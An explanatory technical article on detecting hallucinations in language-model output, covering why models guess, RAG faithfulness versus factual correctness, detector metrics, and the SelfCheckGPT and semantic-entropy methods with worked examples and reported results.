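# Detecting unsupported claims in generated text: sampling-based checks such as SelfCheckGPT and faithfulness scores such as RAGAS

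## What is being checked, and against what?

Hallucination detection means finding statements in a language model's text that are false or unsupported. A wrong date can read as fluently as a right one. Two families of automatic check work on the finished text. Sampling checks, such as SelfCheckGPT, draw several answers to the same prompt and measure how much they disagree. Faithfulness scoring, as in the RAGAS toolkit, splits an answer into claims and calculates the share that a second model, called the verifier, judges to be supported by source passages. Both are reference-free, meaning that neither needs a correct answer written by a person.

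### Why models write unsupported text

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace hallucinations to two stages of building a model. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur often enough to learn, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. If it is missing from the training text, the model has little to go on beyond the general form of a date. The paper proves, for a simplified setting, that a pretrained model's hallucination rate on such arbitrary facts is at least roughly the fraction of them that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get the capitals of countries wrong, since these appear many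 times in training.

The proof uses the model's own probabilities to sort a mixture of half valid statements and half random errors, counting a statement as valid if its probability exceeds a threshold. The model's error rate when generating text is at least twice its error rate in this sorting, minus two corrections, one for the ratio of valid statements to possible errors and one for poor calibration. A model can distinguish a true birthday from a false one only if the true one appeared in the training text, so it often sorts birthdays wrongly and often generates false ones. This holds even if the training text contains no mistakes.

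Later training removes many of these errors, but the usual way of scoring models works against it. Most benchmarks give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than an abstention, so developers who use these scores to choose between models favor models that guess. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answers slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but more than three quarters of o4-mini's answers are wrong. GPT-5-mini abstains more often and makes far fewer errors.

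Guesses of this kind often change from one attempt to the next, and sampling checks depend on this. An earlier version of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports asking DeepSeek-V3 three times for the first author's birthday, with the instruction to respond only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong.

### Retrieval-augmented generation

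Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) gives a model relevant text when it receives a question. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe the process in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing*. The operator first splits a collection of documents into chunks (about 128 tokens is enough for question answering), turns each chunk into a vector of numbers and stores the vectors in an index. When a question arrives, a retriever finds the chunks that best match it, by shared words or by similarity of meaning. The system combines these chunks with the question, most simply by placing them in the prompt, and the model writes its answer. The operator can update the collection without retraining the model. A later check can compare the answer with the chunks in the prompt, which are the *evidence*.

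RAG reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it. The retriever can miss the relevant passage, and the model can misstate a relevant passage or add material from its training. Kalai and colleagues also pointed out in 2025 that benchmarks giving no credit for abstaining still reward guessing when the search finds no clear answer.

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight RAG systems on 317 questions about the European Union's data protection regulation (the GDPR) and a national civil code. Depending on the system and the body of law, between 8.3% and 48.3% of answers contained at least one unsupported or contradicted claim. The system with the lowest rates, GPT-5 with a keyword retriever, made about 18 claims per answer on the GDPR. Only 1.5% of those claims were hallucinated, but 20.1% of the answers contained at least one.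 Longer answers have more claims that could be hallucinated, and a single verdict on the whole answer doesn't show which ones are.

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, conclude that because such errors persist, prevention needs to be combined with detection after the text is generated. The exact wording that someone is about to rely on exists only at that point, and the operator can still withhold the answer or pass it to a person.

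### An invented example

In this invented example, someone asks a RAG system about Aldmoor Bridge, and the retriever finds a passage with three facts: Ruth Calder designed the bridge, it opened in 1932, and it is 410 metres long. The model answers that Calder designed the bridge and that it opened in 1934, is 410 metres long and carries two railway lines. The operator then runs the same prompt, including the passage, five more times.

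| Claim in the answer | In the passage | In the five further samples |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth Calder designed the bridge | Same | Calder in all five |
| It opened in 1934 | 1932 | 1934 in two, 1932 in two, 1931 in one |
| It is 410 metres long | Same | 410 metres in four |
| It carries two railway lines | Nothing on the subject | Two railway lines in all five |

A faithfulness score compares the claims in the first column with the passage in the second, and a sampling check compares them with the samples in the third. The opening date looks doubtful in both comparisons, but the railway lines look doubtful only when compared with the passage, because every sample repeats them.

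### Faithful and factually correct

Neither comparison is with the world itself. An answer is *faithful* if the evidence supports every claim in it, whether or not the evidence is true. It is *factually correct* if its claims are true of the world, whether or not the evidence contains them. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, turn the two ideas into rules for labelling an answer. They wrote the rules for short reference answers in question-answering datasets, but the same rules apply with retrieved passages in that role:

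- An answer is unfaithful if it contains any claim that the evidence does not support.
- An answer is factually wrong if it contains any claim that the evidence contradicts, or any specific, checkable claim (a name, a date, a number) that is false.

Here *E* is the evidence, *c* is a claim, *E* ⊨ *c* means that the evidence supports the claim, and ¬*c* is the claim's denial. The first rule applies if *E* ⊭ *c* for some claim in the answer. The second applies if, for some claim, *E* ⊨ ¬*c*, or *c* is checkable and false. Lack of support is a weaker condition than contradiction, so the two labels can differ when the evidence neither supports nor contradicts a claim.

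Checking an answer for faithfulness to a reference and checking it for factual correctness often give the same label. If the question is the capital of France and the reference is "Paris", then "Paris" passes both checks and "Lyon" fails both. "Paris, founded in 1887" also fails both, because one false detail is enough to fail an answer even if its main claim is right. "I am not sure" passes both, since it makes no claim about France. The labels differ when an answer adds something true that is not in the reference. If the question is the colour of a clear sky and the reference is "Blue", a model may answer that it is blue, "specifically a shade known as cerulean". The extra detail is factually correct but unfaithful to the reference.

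For a single claim there are four possible combinations. The bridge can illustrate them all, given some assumptions about the facts.

| | True of the world | False of the world |
|---|---|---|
| **The evidence supports it** | "Calder designed it", if she did | "It is 410 metres long", if the passage has a misprint and the real length is 401 metres |
| **The evidence does not support it** | "It carries two railway lines", if trains do run on it | "It opened in 1934", if 1932 is right |

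The top right cell holds a claim that accurately repeats a false passage. It gets full marks for faithfulness, which is correct by that standard because the error is in the document collection. The bottom left cell holds a true claim that the model added without support from the retrieved text, which lowers the faithfulness score.

A true claim can also contradict the evidence. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the context gives 2001 as the year Google was founded and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the context. Under a literal reading of the second rule, this answer is factually wrong because any conflict with the reference counts as an error. That is reasonable when the reference is a vetted answer in a dataset. But retrieved passages can be outdated or wrong, so for them only the second half of the rule, about truth, is a sound test of factual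 correctness.

The right standard depends on the use. A lawyer who asks what a contract provides wants faithfulness, and a plausible clause from another contract is a serious error. Someone who asks a general question may welcome true information that the source doesn't contain. Valjakka and colleagues accept faithfulness as the usual target in RAG and summarization, and object only when a benchmark meant to measure factual correctness labels its answers by faithfulness instead.

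The literature does not consistently distinguish faithfulness from factuality. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) defines faithfulness as consistency with the source and treats it as the opposite of hallucination. It also notes that some researchers take the source itself as the standard of fact, which removes the distinction. Kalai and colleagues use "hallucination" to mean a plausible falsehood. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts unsupported claims or false ones.

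### Contradicted and unmentioned claims

Unfaithful claims come in two kinds. The evidence may contradict a claim, as with the opening date of 1934, or not mention it, as with the railway lines. These are usually called *intrinsic* and *extrinsic* hallucinations. The terms come from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), which defined intrinsic hallucination a little more broadly, to include any misuse of the document's own material. In one of the paper's examples, a summary called Sadiq Khan a former mayor, although he was a candidate for mayor of London in the source article. Another summary placed the election in 2016. This was an extrinsic hallucination because the article did not give the year, but the year was correct and also appeared in the journalist's own summary.

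If the evidence is true, a claim that contradicts it is false, but a claim it doesn't mention could be true or false, and the evidence alone can't settle which. In 2020, Maynez and colleagues had three annotators mark each of 2,500 pairs of an article and a one-sentence summary, written by either a person or a model. Most of the hallucinations were extrinsic, meaning they added information the article neither supported nor contradicted. Over 90% of these additions were erroneous, so treating an addition as an error was nearly always right. That figure should not be assumed to hold for present models, which encode far more knowledge. Even in the 2020 study, the pretrained models had the largest share of true additions, and *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025), a later survey, describes extrinsic content as often accurate.

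Das and colleagues report contradicted claims separately, which would help show how common each of the two kinds is in current RAG systems, but their figures are inconsistent. For GPT-5 with the keyword retriever on the civil code, they report that 8.3% of answers contain an unsupported or contradicted claim and 16.6% contain a contradicted claim. By their definitions, the second group is part of the first, so it cannot be larger.

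Some researchers, including Kalai and colleagues (2025), instead define "extrinsic" relative to a model's training data or the outside world, so that it means something close to "factually wrong". The terms "contradicted" and "unmentioned" avoid this ambiguity. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) traces how the definitions shifted as models moved from narrow tasks to open-ended writing, and notes that the choice of definition determines what a benchmark measures.

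### Measures of a detector's performance

Researchers test a detector on answers that people have already labelled, and count how often its results match the labels. For example, people might label 30 of 100 answers unfaithful, while the detector flags 40.

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People find it unfaithful** | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| **People find it faithful** | 16 | 54 | 70 |
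| **Total** | 40 | 60 | 100 |

Eight measures recur in the literature. Four can be calculated from these counts, while the other four require the detector's scores from before a flagging threshold is applied.

| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of flagged answers that are unfaithful | 24/40 = 0.60 |
| Recall | Share of unfaithful answers that the detector flags | 24/30 = 0.80 |
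| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R) | 0.69 |
| Cohen's kappa | Agreement beyond chance: (observed − expected)/(1 − expected) | (0.78 − 0.54)/0.46 = 0.52 |
| AUROC | Chance that a random unfaithful answer gets a higher warning score than a random faithful one; 0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect | Needs scores |
| AUC-PR | Area under the curve of precision against recall as the threshold moves; guessing gives about the share of unfaithful answers, here 0.30 | Needs scores |
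| Pearson correlation | How closely scores and human ratings follow a straight line, from −1 to 1 | Needs scores |
| Spearman correlation | The same calculation on ranks: whether scores put answers in the order that people do | Needs scores |

The expected agreement of 0.54 in kappa is how often two independent labellers would agree by chance if one flagged 40% of answers and the other 30%. They would both flag 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 of the answers and both pass 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Kappa can also measure agreement between two human annotators.

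F1 needs particular care. A detector that flags all 100 answers has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.30, so its F1 is 0.46 even though it does not distinguish faithful answers from unfaithful ones. Its kappa is 0. F1 also depends on which class the researcher treats as the target. If the task is to find the faithful answers, the original detector, with its counts unchanged, has a precision of 0.90, a recall of 0.77 and an F1 of 0.83.

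## How does SelfCheckGPT turn disagreement between samples into a score?

SelfCheckGPT scores each sentence of an answer by how poorly other sampled answers to the same prompt support it. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) designed it for models that outsiders can reach only through a company's interface. The method is "black-box" because it needs only the text a model produces, and "zero-resource" because it uses no database or search engine.

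SelfCheckGPT relies on the hypothesis that a model's sampled answers should repeat the same facts if its training covered the subject well, and should diverge and contradict one another if the model is inventing facts. Manakul and colleagues explain this with next-word probabilities. After "Lionel Messi is a", most of the probability goes to "footballer" and almost none to "carpenter". After "John Smith is a", the probability spreads over many occupations, so repeated samples give different ones. The three different birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai fit the same pattern.

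### The procedure

The check has four steps:

1. The model writes the main answer at temperature 0. Temperature controls randomness, and at 0 the model favors the most probable wording.
2. The model answers the same prompt *N* more times at temperature 1, where it draws each word in proportion to its probability. Manakul and colleagues used *N* = 20.
3. A comparison method gives every sentence of the main answer a score, normally from 0 (the samples agree with it) to 1 (they do not).
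4. The mean of the sentence scores is the score of the whole passage.

SelfCheckGPT scores only the main answer. It uses the samples for comparison, and the user never needs to see them. It doesn't treat any sample as the correct one, so a high score shows that a sentence is inconsistent with the samples but not which version is right.

### Five comparison methods

Manakul and colleagues tried five methods for the third step. In the formulas below, *r* is a sentence of the main answer and *S*₁ to *S*_N are the samples.

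BERTScore measures how similar two sentences are. It represents each word as a vector that depends on the word's context, then matches every word with the most similar word in the other sentence. SelfCheckGPT finds the closest sentence in each sample, averages these similarities and subtracts the result from 1:

score(*r*) = 1 − (1/*N*) Σₙ maxₖ *B*(*r*, *s*ₙₖ)

Here *B* is the similarity and *s*ₙₖ is sentence *k* of sample *n*. This method's weakness is that sentences stating different facts can have nearly the same wording. "It opened in 1934" and "It opened in 1932" share every word but one, so their similarity is high.

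The question-answering method turns the sentence into multiple-choice questions, such as "When did Aldmoor Bridge open?" with four possible years. A second model answers each question from the main answer and then from each sample. If *m* samples lead to the same choice as the main answer and *n* lead to a different one, the simplest score is *n*/(*m* + *n*). In the earlier bridge example, two samples match on the opening year and three do not, so the score is 0.6.

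Manakul and colleagues refined this count with Bayes' theorem. Let β₁ be the probability that a sample gives a different choice when the sentence is false, and β₂ the probability that it gives the same choice when the sentence is true. If true and false are equally likely at the start, the probability that the sentence is false is

score(*r*) = γ₂ⁿ / (γ₁ᵐ + γ₂ⁿ), where γ₁ = β₂/(1 − β₁) and γ₂ = β₁/(1 − β₂)

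If β₁ and β₂ are both 0.8, γ₁ and γ₂ both equal 4. Two matches and three mismatches then give a score of 4³/(4² + 4³) = 0.8, which is higher than the share of mismatches, 0.6. A sample that barely addresses the question counts as a fraction of a match or mismatch. The sentence's final score is the average over its questions.

The n-gram method uses no neural network at the comparison stage. It counts how often each word, or short sequence of words, occurs in the samples and the main answer together, and turns the counts into probabilities *p*. The score is either the average surprise of the sentence's *J* words or the surprise of its rarest word:

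average: −(1/*J*) Σⱼ log *p*(*w*ⱼ)  maximum: maxⱼ [−log *p*(*w*ⱼ)]

Suppose the main answer about the bridge and its five samples contain 150 words in all. "Calder" occurs six times, so its probability is 0.04 and its surprise, using natural logarithms, is 3.2. "1934" occurs three times, so its probability is 0.02 and its surprise is 3.9. No word has a probability of zero, because the count includes the main answer. Unlike the other scores, this one has no upper limit.

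The fourth method uses an entailment model, a classifier trained to decide whether one text implies, contradicts or is neutral to another. The classifier (DeBERTa-v3-large) reads a whole sample and then the sentence. It produces a raw score *z*ₑ for entailment and *z*_c for contradiction, and SelfCheckGPT discards its third output, for neutral. The sentence's score is the average probability of contradiction over the samples:

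*P*ₙ = exp(*z*_c) / [exp(*z*ₑ) + exp(*z*_c)]  score(*r*) = (1/*N*) Σₙ *P*ₙ

The formula discards the neutral output and uses only the entailment and contradiction outputs. A sample that never mentions the bridge's length neither implies nor contradicts "410 metres", but the formula still assigns it a probability of contradiction based on those two outputs, even though both are weak.

The fifth method asks a language model directly. The prompt contains one sample as context and one sentence, and asks whether the context supports the sentence. "Yes" counts as 0, "no" as 1 and any other reply as 0.5:

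score(*r*) = (1/*N*) Σₙ *x*ₙ, where *x*ₙ is 0, 1 or 0.5

The prompt asks whether a sample supports the sentence, so a sample that omits a fact should produce a "no", just as one that contradicts it does. This makes the prompt version stricter about omissions than the entailment version, but it also takes more compute. Checking an eight-sentence passage against 20 samples requires 160 separate questions, in addition to generating the samples.

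### The bridge example

The prompt version gives these scores for the invented answer about Aldmoor Bridge if each claim is in its own sentence and the checking model makes no mistakes.

| Claim | Samples that support it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth Calder designed the bridge | 5 of 5 | 0.0 |
| It opened in 1934 | 2 of 5 | 0.6 |
| It is 410 metres long | 4 of 5 | 0.2 |
| It carries two railway lines | 5 of 5 | 0.0 |

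The wrong year correctly gets the highest score. But the unsupported railway claim scores as safe, while the length, which the retrieved passage supports, scores as more doubtful. If the railway claim is also false, it is a *self-consistent error*, and more samples would not expose it if the model kept repeating it.

The passage score is the mean, 0.2, which doesn't show the 0.6 for the year. A long passage with one invented date can therefore score lower than a short passage with several mild disagreements.

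The score also depends on how the model divides its answer into sentences. If all four claims are in one sentence, the checking model gives a single verdict on all of them for each sample. The three samples with a different year each produce a "no", so the sentence scores 0.6. If the sample with a different length is one of the two that give 1934, it produces a fourth "no" and the score rises to 0.8. In both cases, the user can't tell from the score that the year is the main problem.

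### The 2023 experiment

Manakul and colleagues tested the five methods on WikiBio, a dataset of Wikipedia biographies. To avoid very obscure subjects, they chose 238 people from the longest fifth of the articles in its test set. They had GPT-3 (text-davinci-003) write a Wikipedia-style passage about each person. Annotators labelled 39.9% of the resulting 1,908 sentences as majorly inaccurate, meaning unrelated to the person, 33.1% as containing a smaller error and 27.0% as accurate. The first two groups, 73% of the sentences, counted as non-factual. The labels record whether sentences are true, so the experiment tested whether SelfCheckGPT finds false sentences, without using retrieved evidence.

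For sentences labelled by two people, Cohen's kappa was 0.595 with three classes and 0.748 with two, so the annotators agreed more often on whether a sentence was wrong than on how wrong it was.

The experiment included two kinds of baseline that need word probabilities. One used GPT-3's own probabilities for the words it had written. The other passed GPT-3's text to LLaMA-30B and used that model's probabilities as a proxy, for cases where the original ones are not available. The table gives AUC-PR for sentences and Pearson correlation with human scores for passages, all multiplied by 100.

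| Method | Non-factual sentences | Factual sentences | Passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 72.96 | 27.04 | – |
| LLaMA-30B proxy, highest entropy | 80.92 | 37.90 | 35.57 |
| GPT-3, average surprise | 83.21 | 53.97 | 57.04 |
| GPT-3, highest surprise | 87.51 | 50.46 | 57.83 |
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 81.96 | 44.23 | 58.18 |
| SelfCheckGPT, question answering | 84.26 | 48.14 | 61.07 |
| SelfCheckGPT, single words, highest surprise | 85.63 | 58.47 | 64.71 |
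| SelfCheckGPT, entailment model | 92.50 | 66.08 | 74.14 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt | 93.42 | 67.09 | 78.32 |

Chance alone would score 72.96 for non-factual sentences, so the prompt version's 93.42 covers about three quarters of the distance from chance to a perfect score. For factual sentences, where chance is 27.04, its 67.09 covers a little over half of the distance.

Manakul and colleagues also ran a harder test, in which they removed the passages where every sentence was majorly inaccurate and tested how well the detectors found the majorly inaccurate sentences in the rest. The prompt version's AUC-PR was 53.19, against 29.72 for chance. This version was much better at separating false sentences from true ones across the whole dataset than at finding the worst sentences in a mixed passage.

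All five versions used the same 20 samples, so the differences between them come from the comparison step. Three of the five were worse at finding non-factual sentences than a simpler baseline that scores each sentence by its least probable word under GPT-3. The other two, which judge whether a sample supports or contradicts the sentence, did much better. Among the three weaker versions, counting single words did better than BERTScore and question answering, probably because an invented name or date is often the rarest word in its sentence.

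A word can be improbable because the fact is doubtful or because the model could have phrased the sentence in many other ways, and this ambiguity helps to explain the gap. When LLaMA serves as the proxy, it can also assign a low probability to an ordinary word merely because GPT-3 writes in a different style. LLaMA's best correlation with the human passage scores was 35.57, well below that of every version of SelfCheckGPT.

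### Changing the samples and the checking model

More samples improved the results, but the gains shrank as the number grew. The n-gram method needed the most samples before its performance levelled off, which makes sense because it estimates probabilities by counting.

Taking more samples makes it more likely that at least one will reveal a detail the model changes only occasionally. Suppose a model changes a detail in 10% of its answers. The probability that no sample shows the change is 0.9ᴺ for N samples, which is 81% with two samples, 59% with five and 12% with 20. Using few samples also makes the score coarse. With five samples and clear yes-or-no verdicts, the only possible scores are 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.

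In the prompt version's main results, ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) checked text written by GPT-3. Manakul and colleagues also had GPT-3 check its own text, and its scores tracked the human scores better than the word-counting method's did, though slightly less well than ChatGPT's. Weaker models of the time, including LLaMA, could not compare texts reliably when prompted. The "self" in the method's name refers to the samples, which must come from the model being examined. The checker can be any model that is good enough at comparing two texts.

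In another test, Manakul and colleagues replaced the samples with the real Wikipedia text about each person, and the prompt version's passage-level correlation rose from 78.32 to 85.90. Comparing each sentence with a reference document makes the procedure close to a faithfulness check, so the increase estimates how much is lost by using the model's other answers instead of a good source. The loss is fairly small in this dataset, but the comparison favors sampling, since GPT-3's errors about these people seem to have varied a lot from one answer to the next.

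The word-counting method performed much worse with the Wikipedia text because a single passage has too few words to give useful frequencies. A method that does well with 20 samples may therefore not be a good choice when a source is available.

### Limits of the WikiBio test

The experiment covers one model, and its passages are nearly all about individual people. Biographies consist largely of names, dates, places and jobs. An invented detail of this kind has many equally plausible alternatives, so the samples are likely to disagree. There is much less room for disagreement when the question is yes-or-no, or when the model has learned a popular misconception from many documents. Manakul and colleagues acknowledged that the method needed tests on a wider range of subjects.

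The error rate in the WikiBio test is also far higher than in many current systems. Suppose a detector flags 80% of false sentences and 10% of true ones. If 73% of sentences are false, as in the WikiBio test, 96% of its flags are right. Das and colleagues reported that only 1.5% of claims were hallucinated for GPT-5 with a keyword retriever on the GDPR. At that rate, about 11% of the flags would be right, even though the detector is just as good at separating true from false. The high AUC-PR values of 2023 therefore do not indicate how many false alarms SelfCheckGPT would raise on a system that is usually right.

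Class imbalance also affects plain accuracy, because a detector that labels every sentence in the dataset non-factual is right 73% of the time. *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation* (2024) uses the dataset but, for this reason, treats accuracy on it only as a reference point.

These limits have mattered for later research because the dataset had no close substitute. Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *FactSelfCheck*, could find no other dataset built for testing sampling checks on long passages. They also note that it has only a test portion. Anyone who tunes a flagging threshold on it is therefore using the same passages to tune and evaluate the detector, which makes the result look better than it should. They object that six settings of a competing method, GCA, were tuned this way. To give researchers a second option, they built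 FavaMultiSamples, which has human labels and covers questions from several fields.

Sawczyn and colleagues also address the problem of sentences with several claims. Their method has a language model convert the answer into triples such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure), and does the same for each sample. In its simplest form, the score of a fact *f* is the share of samples that lack it:

score(*f*) = 1 − (number of samples containing *f*)/*N*

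A sentence's score is the mean or the maximum of its facts' scores. If all four claims about the bridge were in one sentence, the maximum would still be the 0.6 for its opening year. At the sentence level, the method performs about as well as the leading sampling checks, including SelfCheckGPT, but it is more useful when a model tries to correct its answer. Giving the model a list of suspect facts increased the factual content by 35.5% over a baseline, while giving it the sentences that SelfCheckGPT had flagged increased it by 10.6%. A flagged sentence doesn't show which part is suspect, so the model may change a part that was right.

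### Results on newer models

In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) compared 16 detectors on 17 datasets. They ran the BERTScore and entailment versions of SelfCheckGPT with five samples at temperature 1. GPT-4o-mini used reference answers to label each whole response as correct or hallucinated. The table gives the average AUROC, in percent, on eight question-answering datasets. Random guessing would score 50.

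| Detector | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheckGPT, BERTScore | 72.91 | 71.20 | 62.06 | 60.25 |
| SelfCheckGPT, entailment model | 73.69 | 69.80 | 62.57 | 62.91 |
| Lexical similarity of samples | 65.69 | 71.02 | 59.53 | 60.85 |
| The model's stated confidence | 68.46 | 63.00 | 61.94 | 64.44 |
| Perplexity | 75.99 | 71.24 | 66.64 | 67.20 |

Perplexity is the exponential of a text's average word surprise, so the two rank answers the same way. In 2023, the average-surprise baseline did far worse than SelfCheckGPT's entailment version on GPT-3's biographies. Here, perplexity does better than both versions of SelfCheckGPT on all four models, and it needs only one answer. Answer length is a likely reason. Many of these questions call for a few words, most of which state the fact itself, while the probability of many words in a biography depends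 mainly on style.

The comparison is only a partial retest because it leaves out the prompt version, which was the strongest in 2023, and uses a quarter as many samples. Still, it shows that the original ranking doesn't hold for every task and model.

The results vary even more outside question answering, and neither comparison method is a safe default for all kinds of text. The entailment version's AUROC ranges from 50.49 on science problems with Qwen3-14B to 80.97 on mathematics with Llama-3.1-8B. With the Llama model, the BERTScore version does better on science problems (73.92 against 52.55), but the entailment version does better on mathematics (80.97 against 73.36).

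Averaged over all tasks on Llama-3.2-3B, the BERTScore version scores 69.25, the entailment version 67.86 and plain lexical similarity between samples 69.16, all well above the 57.99 for the model's stated confidence. So comparing samples helps, but on this model the more elaborate comparisons do little better than measuring shared wording. Li and colleagues also found that methods using repeated generation consistently need more computation than those that reuse a single answer, and that the extra computation was easier to justify for reasoning and code than for question answering.

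### Current use and implementations

SelfCheckGPT is now mostly a baseline for newer detectors, and researchers choose a version to suit their budget and task. *Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) uses the entailment version to balance performance and efficiency. That version runs on a small classifier and scored only about one point below the prompt version on sentences in the 2023 results. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) uses the n-gram version but converts its score to a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means more consistent. The original scale runs in the opposite direction, so a high score can mean opposite things in different implementations.

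For answers that are lists of items, the comparison can be simpler still. *KG-Guard* (2026) studies questions whose answers are entries in a structured knowledge base, and scores each entry by the share of samples that omit it, so no model has to judge the meaning of a sentence. This was still the most resource-intensive baseline in the study, because each sample requires another full run of the question-answering system. Semantic entropy, another sampling check, groups whole answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups.

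The original code is available as a Python package called selfcheckgpt, which began with the BERTScore and question-answering methods. According to the changelog on Safety CLI, version 0.1.4 added the entailment model, version 0.1.6 added prompting with open models such as Mistral and Llama, and support for OpenAI's models came later. The last release listed on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, is from March 2024. The package still has some users. Its page on pepy.tech showed 628 downloads over 30 days in August 2026, including automated ones.

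NeMo Guardrails, a library from the chip company NVIDIA for adding checks to applications built on language models, uses a reduced form of SelfCheckGPT. According to NVIDIA's *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking*, its hallucination check is a slight variation on the method. The application draws two extra responses by default and asks a language model whether the original response agrees with them. The developer can set the application to show a response that fails with a warning, or to replace it with "I don't know the answer to that".

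This version needs two extra answers and one comparison, while the 2023 procedure needs 20 answers and a separate comparison of each sentence against each sample. But it gives a single yes or no for the whole response, so it doesn't locate the error. With only two samples, it also has an 81% chance of missing a detail that the model changes in one answer out of ten.

NVIDIA recommends this check when there are no supporting documents. The same library has a separate check for RAG that compares the response with the retrieved chunks.

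## How does semantic entropy measure disagreement in meaning?

Semantic entropy is a sampling check that measures how widely a model's answers to one prompt spread over different meanings. Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability, and highest when all outcomes are equally likely. Entropy over exact wordings can mislead because it counts "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" as two outcomes. A model that is equally likely to write either one looks uncertain even though its answer never changes.

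Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, calculate entropy over meanings rather than wordings. Suppose a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the entropy over wordings is still 0.94, but the entropy over meanings falls to 0.33 because the two Paris answers count as one outcome with probability 0.9.

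### The algorithm

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, refined the method and tested it on more models and datasets. Their version, published in *Nature*, has three steps:

1. The model answers the same prompt *M* times at temperature 1. Farquhar and colleagues used *M* = 10. The model also gives one answer at temperature 0.1, which stands for the answer a user would see.
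2. An entailment model sorts the *M* answers into groups. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other.
3. The check adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and calculates the entropy over the groups.

Two answers go into the same group only if each implies the other, because a precise answer can imply a vague one without meaning the same thing. "It opened in May 1934" implies "It opened in 1934", but the second doesn't imply the first, so they go into separate groups. The entailment model receives the question along with each answer, since "Paris" alone isn't a complete claim. To reduce the number of comparisons, the algorithm compares a new answer only with the first member of each existing group, and starts a new group if none matches.

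The probability *P*(*s*) of an answer *s* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, the words and word pieces that the model writes one at a time. The probability of a group *C* is the sum over its answers, and the semantic entropy is

*P*(*C*) = Σ *P*(*s*) for all *s* in *C*  SE = −Σᵢ *P*(*C*ᵢ) ln *P*(*C*ᵢ)

Farquhar and colleagues first rescale the group probabilities to add up to 1, because the samples cover only some of the possible answers. The product of token probabilities shrinks as an answer gets longer, so they use the average log-probability per token instead of the sum. They acknowledge that this correction has little theoretical justification. Kuhn and colleagues had used a slightly different estimate, the unweighted average of −log *P*(*C*ᵢ) over the groups, so scores from the two papers are not on the same scale.

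The *discrete* version needs only the text of the answers. It replaces each group's probability with the share of samples in that group, |*C*ᵢ|/*M*, and performs about as well as the original. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) argues that the probability of a whole answer can change a lot when the model changes slightly. The discrete version avoids this objection because it doesn't use those probabilities.

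### The bridge example

The table applies the discrete version to the five further samples about Aldmoor Bridge, treating each claim as the answer to a separate question.

| Claim | Sizes of the groups | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth Calder designed the bridge | 5 | 0 |
| It opened in 1934 | 2, 2, 1 | 1.05 |
| It is 410 metres long | 4, 1 | 0.50 |
| It carries two railway lines | 5 | 0 |

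The semantic entropy for the opening year is −(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.2 ln 0.2) = 1.05. The highest possible score with five samples is ln 5 = 1.61, when all five answers differ. Semantic entropy ranks the claims in the same order as SelfCheckGPT, and the unsupported railway claim again scores as safe.

SelfCheckGPT compares the samples with the main answer, while semantic entropy uses only the samples, so its score describes the question rather than any one answer. If four samples gave 1932 and one gave 1934, the semantic entropy would be 0.50 whichever year the main answer gave. SelfCheckGPT's prompt version would give 0.2 if the main answer said 1932 and 0.8 if it said 1934. In practice, the main answer usually belongs to the largest group of samples because the model generates it at a low temperature.

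### Early experiments

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on OPT, a family of open models from Meta. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the largest OPT model they used gave an average of 3.9 different meanings in ten answers when it was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.79 for counting the different meanings. On CoQA, where the model answers from a supporting passage, the answers varied less, with an average of 1.8 meanings when the model was wrong and 1.3 when it was right. The AUROC there was 0.77 for semantic entropy and 0.66 for counting meanings.

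The *Nature* paper covers 30 combinations of six open models and five datasets: trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google queries and school mathematics problems. The models came from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families and answered each question in one sentence. The table gives the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

| Method | Basis of the score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | Spread of ten answers over meanings | 0.790 |
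| P(True) | The model's probability that its answer is true, after seeing its other samples and some marked examples | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | Spread of ten answers over exact wordings | 0.691 |
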